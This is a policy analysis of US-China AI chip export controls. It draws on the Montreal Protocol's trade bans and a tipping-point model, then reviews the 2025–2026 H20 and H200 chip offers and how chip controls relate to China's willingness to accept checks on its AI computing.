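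The record is most relevant to what China might agree not to supply. For instance, China could stop its companies from releasing dangerous models for anyone to download, or from selling AI chips to countries that refuse inspection. As with nuclear weapons, it might see an advantage in keeping such capabilities from others while retaining its own. It would give up sales and influence, as it has before, but it would not first have to accept an American limit on its own research.

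## Did the Montreal Protocol's trade bans bring countries in, and could chip bans do the same?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and to clean circuit boards. The treaty's non-party trade measures restricted members' trade with states that had not joined. China and India refused to sign at first, but they later joined, as has every other member of the United Nations. If the trade measures brought China and India in, a ban on selling chips to states outside a compute agreement might work too.

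### How the bans worked

The treaty took effect in January 1989. The 1987 text of UNEP's *Article 4* set out the restrictions on outsiders in stages. (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme, which administers the treaty.)

- 1990: members stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members.
- 1992: members draw up a list of products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They must stop importing these from non-members within a year of the list taking effect.
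- 1993: developing members stop exporting the chemicals to non-members.
- 1994: members decide whether they can also ban products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards.

Experts found the last of these bans impracticable, so members never adopted it, as the economist Scott Barrett (2008) explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*.

Rich members could still export to non-members under the 1987 text, but from 1993 those sales would count against their own consumption limits. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and the version in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), East Germany's law gazette, stops members from subtracting exports to non-members from that date. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-member would have to count all 100 as consumption. In 1990 members agreed to ban these exports, and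 the amended text of UNEP's *Article 4* applies the ban to all members.

Members also had to discourage exports of CFC technology to countries outside the treaty, and they could not offer those countries new subsidies or credit for building CFC plants. Equipment for recycling the chemicals or making substitutes was exempt. A country outside the treaty that wanted to make its own CFCs instead of importing them would therefore get less foreign help, much as China now gets less help making chips.

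A state could escape the bans without joining the treaty. Members may trade with a non-member if a meeting of the members finds that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and trade rules, and it has supplied supporting data. The exemption at first covered only imports from these states, but members later extended it to exports. Non-members had until 31 March 1993 to report that they complied, according to a note from the Global Atmosphere Division, part of Britain's environment ministry.

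The amended article also counts a state as an outsider for any chemicals added by an amendment it rejected, even if it signed the original treaty. A compute agreement that had to update its thresholds every year or two could use the same rule to discourage members from keeping the old thresholds.

### Time and money for developing countries

Article 5 of the treaty let developing countries delay each cut by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. They still had to reach the same final limits as rich countries.

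That was not enough for China and India. At a conference in London in 1989, both warned that they would not sign unless developed countries paid much of their costs, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). The United States opposed a new fund until President Bush reversed course in June 1990, just before members met again in London. That month, Chinese delegates estimated their country's costs at about $40 million for the first three years, close to UNEP's estimate.

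At the June meeting, members agreed to end the use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000 and to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries would pay developing countries' costs of complying. The fund would have $160 million for its first three years, and $80 million more if China and India joined. The Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990) gives the $240 million total as the upper limit. Half of the extra $80 million would have covered China's estimated costs.

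Three days after the meeting, a British member of parliament welcomed the news that China and India "have been brought within the Montreal protocol" (Hansard (1990), the record of parliamentary debates). But China did not join until June 1991, and India did not join until June 1992.

The money came more slowly than India had hoped. By mid-1995 India had received just over $10 million, while it expected its phase-out to need about $2 billion, according to *The phase continues* in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth. The fund later agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to stop producing CFCs. During the negotiations, India had lowered its demand to $101 million and donors had offered $59 million, according to India Environment Portal's *To fix the hole*. India would get the money in instalments until 2009, so neither side had to trust the other with the whole sum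 at once.

The 1990 amendments also gave developing countries some protection if the help did not arrive. They state that these countries' ability to comply depends on funding and technology transfer. A country that can't comply because the help is inadequate may notify the treaty's secretariat, and members cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to discuss the case. A compute agreement could similarly suspend a member's duties if its chips did not arrive. That would raise q, the probability that access arrives and lasts, because the supplier would lose something by breaking its promise.

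### How a trade ban can tip

Every country benefits from an intact ozone layer, whether or not it gives up CFCs. Without a trade ban, each might prefer to let the others bear the cost. Companies could also move their factories to countries outside the treaty and sell back to members, which economists call leakage. A ban on trade between members and outsiders stops leakage and makes staying out costly.

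Barrett later modelled this choice, and lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) give the formulas. Suppose there are N states, and z others have already joined. Let c be the cost of joining after subtracting what a state gains from its own cut in CFCs. Let g be what a state loses in trade with each state on the other side. Joining pays if

g × z > c + g × (N − 1 − z)

The left side is the trade that a state loses by staying out. The right side is the cost of joining plus the trade it loses with states that are still outside. The benefit from other countries' cuts does not appear, because a state gets it either way. Rearranging gives the tipping point:

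z > (N − 1)/2 + c/(2g)

In an example with invented numbers, there are 100 identical states, c is 10 and g is 0.25. The tipping point is then 69.5, so a state does better by joining once 70 others have joined.

| Others that have joined | Loss from joining | Loss from staying out | Does joining pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.75 | 0 | No |
| 50 | 22.25 | 12.5 | No |
| 69 | 17.5 | 17.25 | No |
| 70 | 17.25 | 17.5 | Yes |
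| 99 | 10 | 24.75 | Yes |

Each state wants to do what most others do, so the two stable outcomes are that everyone joins or that nobody does. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) calls this a coordination game and finds that it is the best that linking trade to a shared problem can achieve. Linking them can also achieve nothing, because if g is only 0.10, a state that stays out when all 99 others have joined loses 9.9, slightly less than the cost of joining.

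The Montreal Protocol could take effect once 11 states had ratified it, if together they accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption, so it did not have to gather 70 small states one by one. Real states differ in size, and the share of an outsider's trade that is with members matters more to it than the number of members.

A threat to ban trade works only if members are willing to carry it out, even though they would lose trade too. Barrett argues that members had good reason to impose the bans, which would prevent leakage, but never had to because the threat was enough. This isn't quite right for China, because the import ban applied to its CFCs for more than a year before it joined. But the ban on exports to outsiders, which would have cut off China's foreign supply, began only after both China and India had joined.

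### A state with its own supply

Suppose that one of the 100 states is large and makes most of what it needs. It loses only 0.10 for each state on the other side, while the rest still lose 0.25. Even if all 99 others joined, it would lose 9.9 by staying out and 10 by joining, so the ban brings in every country except this one.

A modest payment could persuade the country to join. If members covered 3 of its 10 in costs, it would gain from joining once 85 others had joined. The trade ban and the payment would bring it in only if they were used together.

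The large state may also weaken the ban's effect on other outsiders. If it could sell them enough to replace half of what they lost, their loss from staying out would fall to 0.125 for each member, and their tipping point would rise from 70 to 93. Huawei could weaken a chip ban in the same way if it starts exporting chips in quantity.

### What brought states in?

Money was probably the deciding factor for China and India, the two countries that members most wanted to attract. The threat of trade bans had not been enough on its own. Both countries knew about the bans when they refused to sign in 1989, and they joined only after members agreed to their main demand in London. The bans may still have helped, because an offer of $40 million is more persuasive when the alternative is losing markets and suppliers.

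South Korea is better evidence that the trade bans worked. It had begun to make its own CFCs, so it could have managed without imported ones, but it also exported refrigerators, cars and electronics to countries that had joined. It joined in February 1992, fifteen months before the ban on products containing CFCs took effect, and took no money from the fund. Taiwan could not join, because most governments don't recognise it as a state, yet it phased out CFCs too. Both were rich enough to switch and may have wanted to avoid a diplomatic quarrel, so fear for their exports may not be the whole explanation.

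Cheap substitutes lowered every country's cost of joining. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists them among several advantages that made the ozone problem easier to solve than it looks. Scientists agreed on the cause, and the public could easily understand a higher risk of skin cancer. For most countries, the benefits of acting exceeded the costs, and some influential states had reason to act even if no one else did. On this view, the bans mattered less because few countries had a strong reason to stay out.

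Industry had its own reasons to support the treaty. Barrett points out that the companies making CFCs were in the best position to develop and sell the replacements, so the treaty that closed their CFC market also created a new one for them. American companies that expected limits at home also wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits.

These causes are hard to separate statistically. The trade threat applied to every outsider, so researchers can't compare states that faced it with similar states that did not. The timing doesn't separate them either. Seventeen countries joined in the year after June 1990, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. By then the fund existed, but the product ban was also approaching and substitutes were improving.

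Steven Hoffman and colleagues found in 2022 that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, and that those enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to succeed. However, many of these treaties are themselves about trade or finance, where members can easily punish one another by withdrawing a benefit. The finding may therefore be weaker evidence about whether trade bans would help an agreement on another subject.

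The evidence fits an account in which substitutes made joining cheap, the trade bans worried exporters, and money won over large developing countries that would not join under threat alone. China's position on AI is closer to its position in 1990 than to South Korea's, because it is large, has its own industry and wants something in return for joining.

### Certifying countries for AI

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) give the fullest plan for using trade in this way in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and certify countries that enforced them. Each country would license its own frontier models, AI companies and large data centres. The organization would inspect companies directly only if their government asked it to, which should reduce the fear that inspectors would pass secrets to a rival.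 The plan excludes military AI.

Certification would matter because members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

Trager and colleagues take their model mainly from aviation, shipping and finance. A United Nations agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well each country oversees its airlines. The agency can't ground planes, but the United States can bar airlines from countries that fall short. China has a similar rule, and accepts foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet the agency's minimum standards. Beijing already helps to enforce a system in which access to a market depends on an international standard, but it had no reason to think aviation standards were meant to hold Chinese aviation back.

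To keep members from ignoring the bans, the organization could make enforcement a condition of certification. A country that sold chips to an outsider would then risk losing its own access. Punishing a violator usually requires governments to act, but under this rule the penalty would apply unless they acted to stop it.

The same rule could make the agreement collapse faster. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key market left, a cascade of other departures might follow. In the invented example, if 30 members left a full membership of 100, each remaining member would have 69 partners and would be better off leaving too. The departure of the United States or China alone might have as much effect as the departure of many small countries.

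Two later proposals, Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement and the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also include controls on chip exports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a shared list of countries that cannot buy chips without an international licence, but judges that the arrangement would be hard to protect against a member that later decided to break it. This danger is greater for chips than it was for CFCs because so few countries make the essential parts. If South Korea resumed selling its best memory to an outsider, for instance, the other members could not easily make up for it.

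### A ban that ends when a country joins

Under the Montreal Protocol, a country knew in advance how to end the trade bans against it. It could join, or it could comply without joining and have a meeting of the members confirm that it had. The American chip controls list China as a restricted destination and set no conditions it could meet to be removed.

American policy has included both kinds of restriction at once, those a country can ease by signing an agreement and those it cannot. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put most countries in a middle tier, each with a limit of about 50,000 H100-equivalent chips for 2025 to 2027. A government could double its limit by signing an agreement with the United States and aligning its export controls with American security standards, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. China was in the lowest tier and had no such option.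 The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, describes the rule as partly a way to use AI exports as leverage over geopolitical swing states. The Trump administration abandoned the rule before it was clear how many governments would sign.

In Barrett's model, a state's choice depends heavily on whether it expects joining to end the ban. With everyone else in, a typical state in the example loses 24.75 by staying out and only 10 by joining, so it joins. But if it thinks there is only a 40% chance that joining will end the ban, the expected saving falls to 9.9, less than the 10 it would lose, and it stays out. A harsher ban would not help much if it also convinced the state that the ban was permanent.

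The certification proposal does not fully solve this problem. In a footnote, Trager and colleagues say that a country would probably need a certificate to receive chips, but that a certificate would not be sufficient, because existing export restrictions also depend on other factors. China could therefore meet every standard and still receive no chips. For certification to attract China, the United States would have to agree that certified countries could buy a specified minimum quantity of chips, or give up its separate controls on China.

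The two designs also differ under trade law. Trager and colleagues think restrictions based on agreed international standards could satisfy the World Trade Organization's rules if they were effective and no reasonable alternative restricted trade less. A ban that applied to China regardless of its conduct would have to rely more on the national security exception. Few governments would change their chip policy over a trade ruling, but other countries can more easily support a ban that treats countries with similar conduct alike.

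The Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-members that complied with its limits may be the most useful part to copy. Belfield expects an AI agency might begin with American allies and leave China out. If so, members could still agree to sell chips to any non-member that met the same limits and accepted the same checks. China could then buy chips without joining an organisation it regarded as American, though it would still want a say in who judged its compliance.

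### Which trade could members stop?

South Korea's case suggests that a country's own production protects it from an export ban but not from an import ban. Likewise, as Huawei improves, refusing to sell chips to China will hurt China less, but refusing to buy Chinese products could still hurt it a great deal. The import side of the certification proposal might therefore put more pressure on China than the chip ban would.

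It would also be harder to enforce. Montreal's experts gave up on banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, and many goods made with the help of AI present the same difficulty. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a washing machine. Members could more easily ban products that contain an uncertified model, such as robots or driverless cars, or online services that run on one. But a business could download a Chinese model and use it without anyone at the border noticing.

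The threat of a broad import ban would also be hard to believe. Barrett warns that more severe punishments are usually less credible, and that a harsh ban to enforce terms a country considers unfair could start a trade war. If most Chinese factories used Chinese AI, a strict ban would cover much of what China exports. Members would lose those goods, and China could retaliate by withholding critical minerals.

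Narrow threats can work even against a great power. In 2003, after the World Trade Organization ruled against American steel tariffs, the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida citrus fruit. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin. However, the steel tariffs protected only one industry, while under a compute agreement China would have to limit a technology it considers central to its economy and armed forces.

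The cost of joining is probably the biggest difference from the ozone treaty. CFC makers could switch to other chemicals, but a developer that reaches a limit on training has no equally good substitute for more compute. China's estimate of its costs for the first three years under the Montreal Protocol was less than a thousandth of what Alibaba alone plans to spend on AI in three years. No fund is likely to compensate China on that scale, so members would have to offer something else, such as a secure supply of chips or equal limits on American labs.

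## What did China do when it was offered chips with conditions?

The United States has offered China two advanced AI chips with conditions, the H20 in 2025 and the more powerful H200 in 2026. Both times the Chinese government held back companies that wanted to buy them. These offers provide the most direct evidence on whether access to American chips still works as an inducement, although the United States did not ask China for any commitment on AI safety in either case.

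### The H20 offer

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments. The administration changed course that summer, during trade negotiations with Beijing. On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would get export licences and pay the US government 15% of their revenue from China. Later that month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2–5 billion of H20s to China if "geopolitical" issues were resolved.

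American officials did little to make the offer attractive to Beijing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) describes China's response up to mid-August. After a White House official suggested that Nvidia chips could carry location tracking to combat smuggling, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had security risks. Nvidia replied that its chips had no "kill switches and back doors". On 10 August a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster called the H20 neither advanced nor safe. Two days later Bloomberg reported that officials had warned companies against using Nvidia's chips in government-related work.

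Chinese companies did not buy many H20s, though an analyst quoted by Gordon had expected them to buy the chips anyway because they badly needed them. In November Kress told investors that large orders "never materialized", which she blamed on geopolitics and growing competition in China (Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025)). Nvidia made about $60 million from H20s under the August licences, a small fraction of what it had thought possible.

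### What the H200 rule required

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring them into the United States, pay a 25% tariff and ship them to China.

The other terms were set by a January 2026 BIS rule, which covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These limits included the H200 but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A chip also had to be on sale in the United States already when the rule came out. This requirement kept Nvidia from designing a new chip to fit under the limits, as it had with the H20, but it also meant that the offer would lose value as the approved chips aged.

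To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter had to meet these conditions:

- Exports of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the volume shipped to American customers since the chip went on sale. The rule's introduction counts products and its binding text counts TPP, which for a single model comes to the same thing.
- The sales could not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity needed for chips for the United States.
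- The chips could not go to military or intelligence users or to blacklisted companies, and these users could not have remote access to them either.
- The buyer had to describe how it screened its customers and how it physically protected the chips.
- The exporter had to give BIS a list of any customers in China and seven other places who would rent the chips remotely.
- A buyer that rented out the chips could not pass on the weights of models trained on them (the numbers that make up a trained model) to anyone missing from the application, unless BIS agreed.
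- Before each shipment left the United States, an independent American laboratory had to test a sample and confirm that the chips were no more powerful than declared.

BIS could still refuse an exporter that met every condition. It could also disqualify a testing laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters that used that laboratory would lose case-by-case review until they found another. A Chinese company planning a data centre therefore could not count on a second delivery.

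The tariff gave Washington a small financial reason to let sales continue. At 25%, it would raise $600 million on the $2.4 billion of sales that Nvidia eventually reported for its best quarter.

### How many H200s reached China?

Reports from 2026 conflict, partly because they count different things. US approval of a sale did not mean that China had approved it, and a chip in Hong Kong had not necessarily reached the mainland.

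- 25 February: Nvidia said it had a licence to ship a small number of H200s. It was unclear whether Beijing would let them in, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026).
- 21 May: Beijing had still not formally approved imports, although BIS had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies (MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026)).
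- 9 July: Beijing was planning to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers. They would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not do, as Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?*
- 14 July: Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China or Hong Kong and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).
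- 19 August: ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters report.
- 28 August: Nvidia's first H200 shipments to China had brought in less than 1% of its $89 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue (The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026)).
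- 19 September: Chinese customs was still blocking the licensed chips, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.
- 6 November: About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Reuters reported this in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).
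- 17 November: Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, such as the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. She added that it was no longer shipping them (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

Sources also disagree about how many chips Washington let each company buy. Stan gives 75,000, while Now Finance's Chinese-language article *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚* cites a Financial Times figure of 100,000.

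Most of these reports can be reconciled. Assuming an H200 sells for about $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, roughly what the approved companies would have bought if most of them received 10,000 each. At that price, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $18 billion, so Nvidia's sales figure can't include most of them. Stan's report of a blockade is hard to reconcile with the August deliveries, unless customs was stopping bulk shipments while letting small approved ones through.

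Nobody has explained publicly why the shipments stopped. The decision could have been Washington's, Beijing's or Nvidia's own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before, and Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that new American rules had come out the day before the halt. Nvidia itself had trouble predicting this trade. In August it had told investors that it was assuming no revenue from data-centre chips in China for the quarter, in which they brought in $2.4 billion.

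### Does China still want American chips?

*Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that the Chinese authorities do not want American chips, because the United States could exploit China's reliance on them at any time. If Beijing has lost interest altogether, g, the value of access in the earlier illustration, is close to zero, and the United States can't get anything in return for chips.

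Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. They were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with Blackwell chips, which they could not legally import from Nvidia. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no special permission, at a combined list price above $35 billion. If Huawei could meet Chinese companies' needs, smugglers would not have brought in hundreds of thousands of chips, and the companies would not have rented compute in Thailand and Malaysia.

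Companies can want chips that their government doesn't want them to have, but officials in Beijing also seem to see a need for the H200. They let some in for training, and a Shanghai export-control lawyer told Feng that Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the country's computing gap soon. MacCarthy himself says the authorities accept a temporary gap in training chips as better than permanent dependence. So his argument is that China values the chips and fears relying on them.

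The argument that Beijing was indifferent to the chips is stronger for the H20 than for the H200. Gordon reports that Huawei's chips compared well with what Nvidia was then allowed to sell in China. Beijing therefore had little to lose by turning down the H20. A year later, Chinese chips still could not match the H200.

### Fear of dependence

Beijing's handling of the H200 looks like rationing. It wanted companies to buy H200s only for training models and to use Chinese processors for inference, or running the trained models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, according to a July report in The Information cited by AsiaOne. Now Finance reported that Beijing also wanted companies to keep most of the chips the United States allowed them to buy outside the mainland, to support Chinese chipmakers. Companies could use the chips in Hong Kong, but the city lacked the data centres,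 and perhaps the electricity, for so many. Most other places were ruled out because the American rule kept the presumption that licences would be denied for Chinese companies' operations abroad.

At least three fears could explain this policy, and they call for different remedies. If Beijing fears another cut-off, a more believable promise of supply would help. If it fears hidden controls in the chips, as the summons of Nvidia suggests, it would need some way to examine them. But if it fears that Nvidia will take Huawei's customers, a reliable supply could make that more likely, because Chinese companies would have less reason to buy from Huawei. An American promise that raised q, the chance that access lasts, might then also give China more to lose by accepting it.

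This account doesn't fully explain the orders for 3 million graphics cards. If the government is determined to save the inference market for Chinese chips, it should want to stop that purchase too. It may still do so, or officials may worry less about a weaker card that Chinese companies could replace sooner.

Rationing suggests that China might accept enough chips to relieve the shortage in training while Huawei supplies the rest. This is a problem for trading chips for safety, because most proposed agreements would limit the training of frontier models. Washington might be happier to supply chips for inference, but Beijing would rather support its own manufacturers there.

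### Was Beijing holding out for something better?

China turned down the H20 in August 2025, and by December it had been offered the far more powerful H200. Trump had already suggested that he might allow a cut-down Blackwell chip. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that refusing had worked, and that leaving 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong might lead to the offer of a Blackwell.

Beijing also had leverage through rare earths. It had halted exports of them in response to Trump's tariffs, and Gordon thinks Chinese pressure probably helped restore H20 sales to China. That supports Triolo's point that China can use minerals to get chips.

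But holding out doesn't explain everything. Chip controls did not come up when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, according to the US trade representative, whom Stan cites. If China had been refusing chips in order to get Blackwells, it would probably have raised the controls. Beijing began admitting H200s that summer without getting a better offer. Huang had lobbied for months to sell the H200, so Trump might have approved it even if China had bought every H20 available.

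The dates and quantities best fit the explanation that China feared becoming dependent on foreign chips. China may also have been bargaining to some extent, since a government that already wants to limit its purchases loses little by waiting to see whether the offer improves.

### What nobody asked for

The conditions on the H200 protected American customers and were meant to keep the chips from the Chinese armed forces. None required a Chinese developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities or limit the size of a training run. Beijing turned down a sale when it restricted imports, which is weak evidence of how it would respond to a safety agreement.

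The companies that bought H200s accepted some intrusion. The rule required them to let the US government learn how they screened customers and protected their sites and, if they rented out the chips, to accept restrictions on passing on trained models. Beijing let those purchases go ahead, which is modest evidence that such terms are tolerable for tens of thousands of chips. However, the companies were describing their own arrangements, not admitting American inspectors.

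The two governments have kept talks on AI safety apart from the chip trade. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting safety incidents. MacCarthy expected the dialogue to survive even though Congress and the administration were moving to tighten chip controls. Washington has not made safety commitments a condition of its chip offers. If it offered China several years' guaranteed supply of current chips in return for a training limit that also bound American companies, and China refused, that would be much better evidence that access to chips no longer works as an inducement.

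## Have chip controls made China more or less willing to accept checks on its AI computing?

The United States has repeatedly tightened its chip controls since 2023, and China has kept discussing AI risks with it. The two governments have agreed on a few general principles, such as keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. But no Chinese official appears to have publicly accepted foreign inspection of China's compute, and neither the Biden nor the Trump administration seems to have publicly asked for it. We can therefore judge fairly well whether chip controls stop China from talking, but we know much less about whether they change what inspection it would accept.

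### Talks and chip measures since 2023

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open government talks on AI, a month after Washington had widened its chip controls. Officials from both countries still met in Geneva the following May, a week after the Commerce Department revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei. China's government said its diplomats used the meeting to protest against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides held no second round before Biden left office.

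Camp and Bachman (2025) call the results modest in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories. The most significant result came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sixteen days later, BIS extended the chip controls to high-bandwidth memory. China responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but it did not publicly disown the nuclear statement.

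The AI talks then lapsed. Camp and Bachman noted in April 2025 that the new Trump administration had not indicated whether it would continue them. Washington began requiring licences for the H20 that same month, so the lapse may be due as much to the change of president as to Chinese anger over chips.

| Date | Diplomatic step | Nearest chip measures |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to hold talks on AI | Washington widened its controls a month earlier |
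| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | Washington revoked licences to supply Huawei a week earlier |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi agree on human control of nuclear weapons | BIS restricted memory 16 days later |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss AI guardrails in Beijing and sign nothing | BIS had opened H200 sales to review in January; it issued stricter guidance on Chinese companies abroad in May |
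| September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Washington on an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Some Chinese companies had received H200s over the summer |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen | Washington restricted rented compute three days earlier |

The table shows no consistent pattern. Three of the steps came soon after Washington tightened chip controls. The September agreement, which created the only new institutions, followed several months in which Washington had allowed some sales. The May summit also followed a loosening, but Stan reports that it produced no signed document on AI. Six cases under two very different American presidents are too few for a correlation to mean much.

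At the September summit, Xi agreed to talks on AI without getting the looser chip controls he wanted. Loosening them was one of his top requests that week, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The official Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has no item on chips. Item seven sets up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the incident channel, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

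So China did not make easier access to chips a condition of talking about AI safety. It is less clear what Xi was asking for, since Chinese customs officers were holding most of the available H200s in Hong Kong. He may have wanted better chips or the machines to make them.

### The November rule and the Shenzhen summit

On 11 November 2026, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about calls in Congress for tighter chip limits. Guo replied only that China's position was consistent, according to 金融界's report *美官员呼吁收紧对中国获取先进AI芯片的限制，外交部回应* (2026). Five days later, the Commerce Department issued its rule on renting compute to Chinese companies abroad.

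Guo spoke much more sharply on 17 November. He accused the United States of abusing export controls and breaking a consensus between the two sides, and he promised "necessary measures" (Stan, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, 2026). Xi met Trump two days later as planned. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI's security risks and make sure AI always remains under human control.

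American officials described more agreement than Xinhua did. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what this meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report). Xinhua's account mentions neither the guardrails nor the military agreement. Neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne reports any result from the separate AI dialogue due that month.

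Still, the leaders kept talking, as MacCarthy, himself a critic of the controls, had expected. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke had been more pessimistic, writing that the scandal over Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whom press reports linked to an alleged Chinese spy, had ended what little hope there was of cooperation on AI safety.

But the talks were likely to continue anyway, because Xi had other reasons to meet Trump. China was hosting that week's summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and refusing to see Trump would have spoiled Xi's own event. Xi also had a trade truce to protect, which runs until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

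China could also retaliate by restricting mineral exports. It had suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports after Trump and Xi met in South Korea in 2025, and the suspension was due to end on 27 November. Stan describes an unwritten bargain in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting critical minerals. If Beijing responds with mineral controls, it can oppose the chip controls without disrupting the AI talks.

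### The talks that China did suspend

China has broken off security talks over an unrelated dispute before. In July 2024 it suspended the nuclear arms control talks it had begun with the United States the previous November, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. It has not publicly suspended AI talks over chip controls, although it has had several occasions to do so.

One explanation is that Beijing cares more about Taiwan than about chips. Another is that it had less to lose by ending the nuclear talks than it would by ending AI talks. In the nuclear talks, American officials wanted China to be more open about its growing arsenal, which is much smaller than America's, and China had little to gain from agreeing. In AI talks, China can learn about failures in American models and be seen as one of two leading powers, and so far nobody has asked it to reveal much.

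The second explanation fits what happened next. Four months after China suspended the arms control talks, Xi agreed to the statement on AI and nuclear weapons. The talks might have led to greater openness about China's forces, while the statement required none. Inspections of data centres would be more like the talks than the statement.

### How far has China gone?

Chinese officials say consistently that they want to talk. On 28 September Guo said China was ready to continue exchanges through the new AI dialogue but also wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. On 16 November, the day of the new chip rule, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to closed and exclusive groups when asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. She then confirmed that China was still in contact with Washington about the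 summit, according to China News Service, which reported both remarks.

Xi told Trump in September that the right course was to draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", according to the Chinese account of the meeting quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). Xi may have been complaining about the chip controls, but the remark also gives some reason to doubt that he would accept inspectors, because inspection is a way for rivals to guard against each other.

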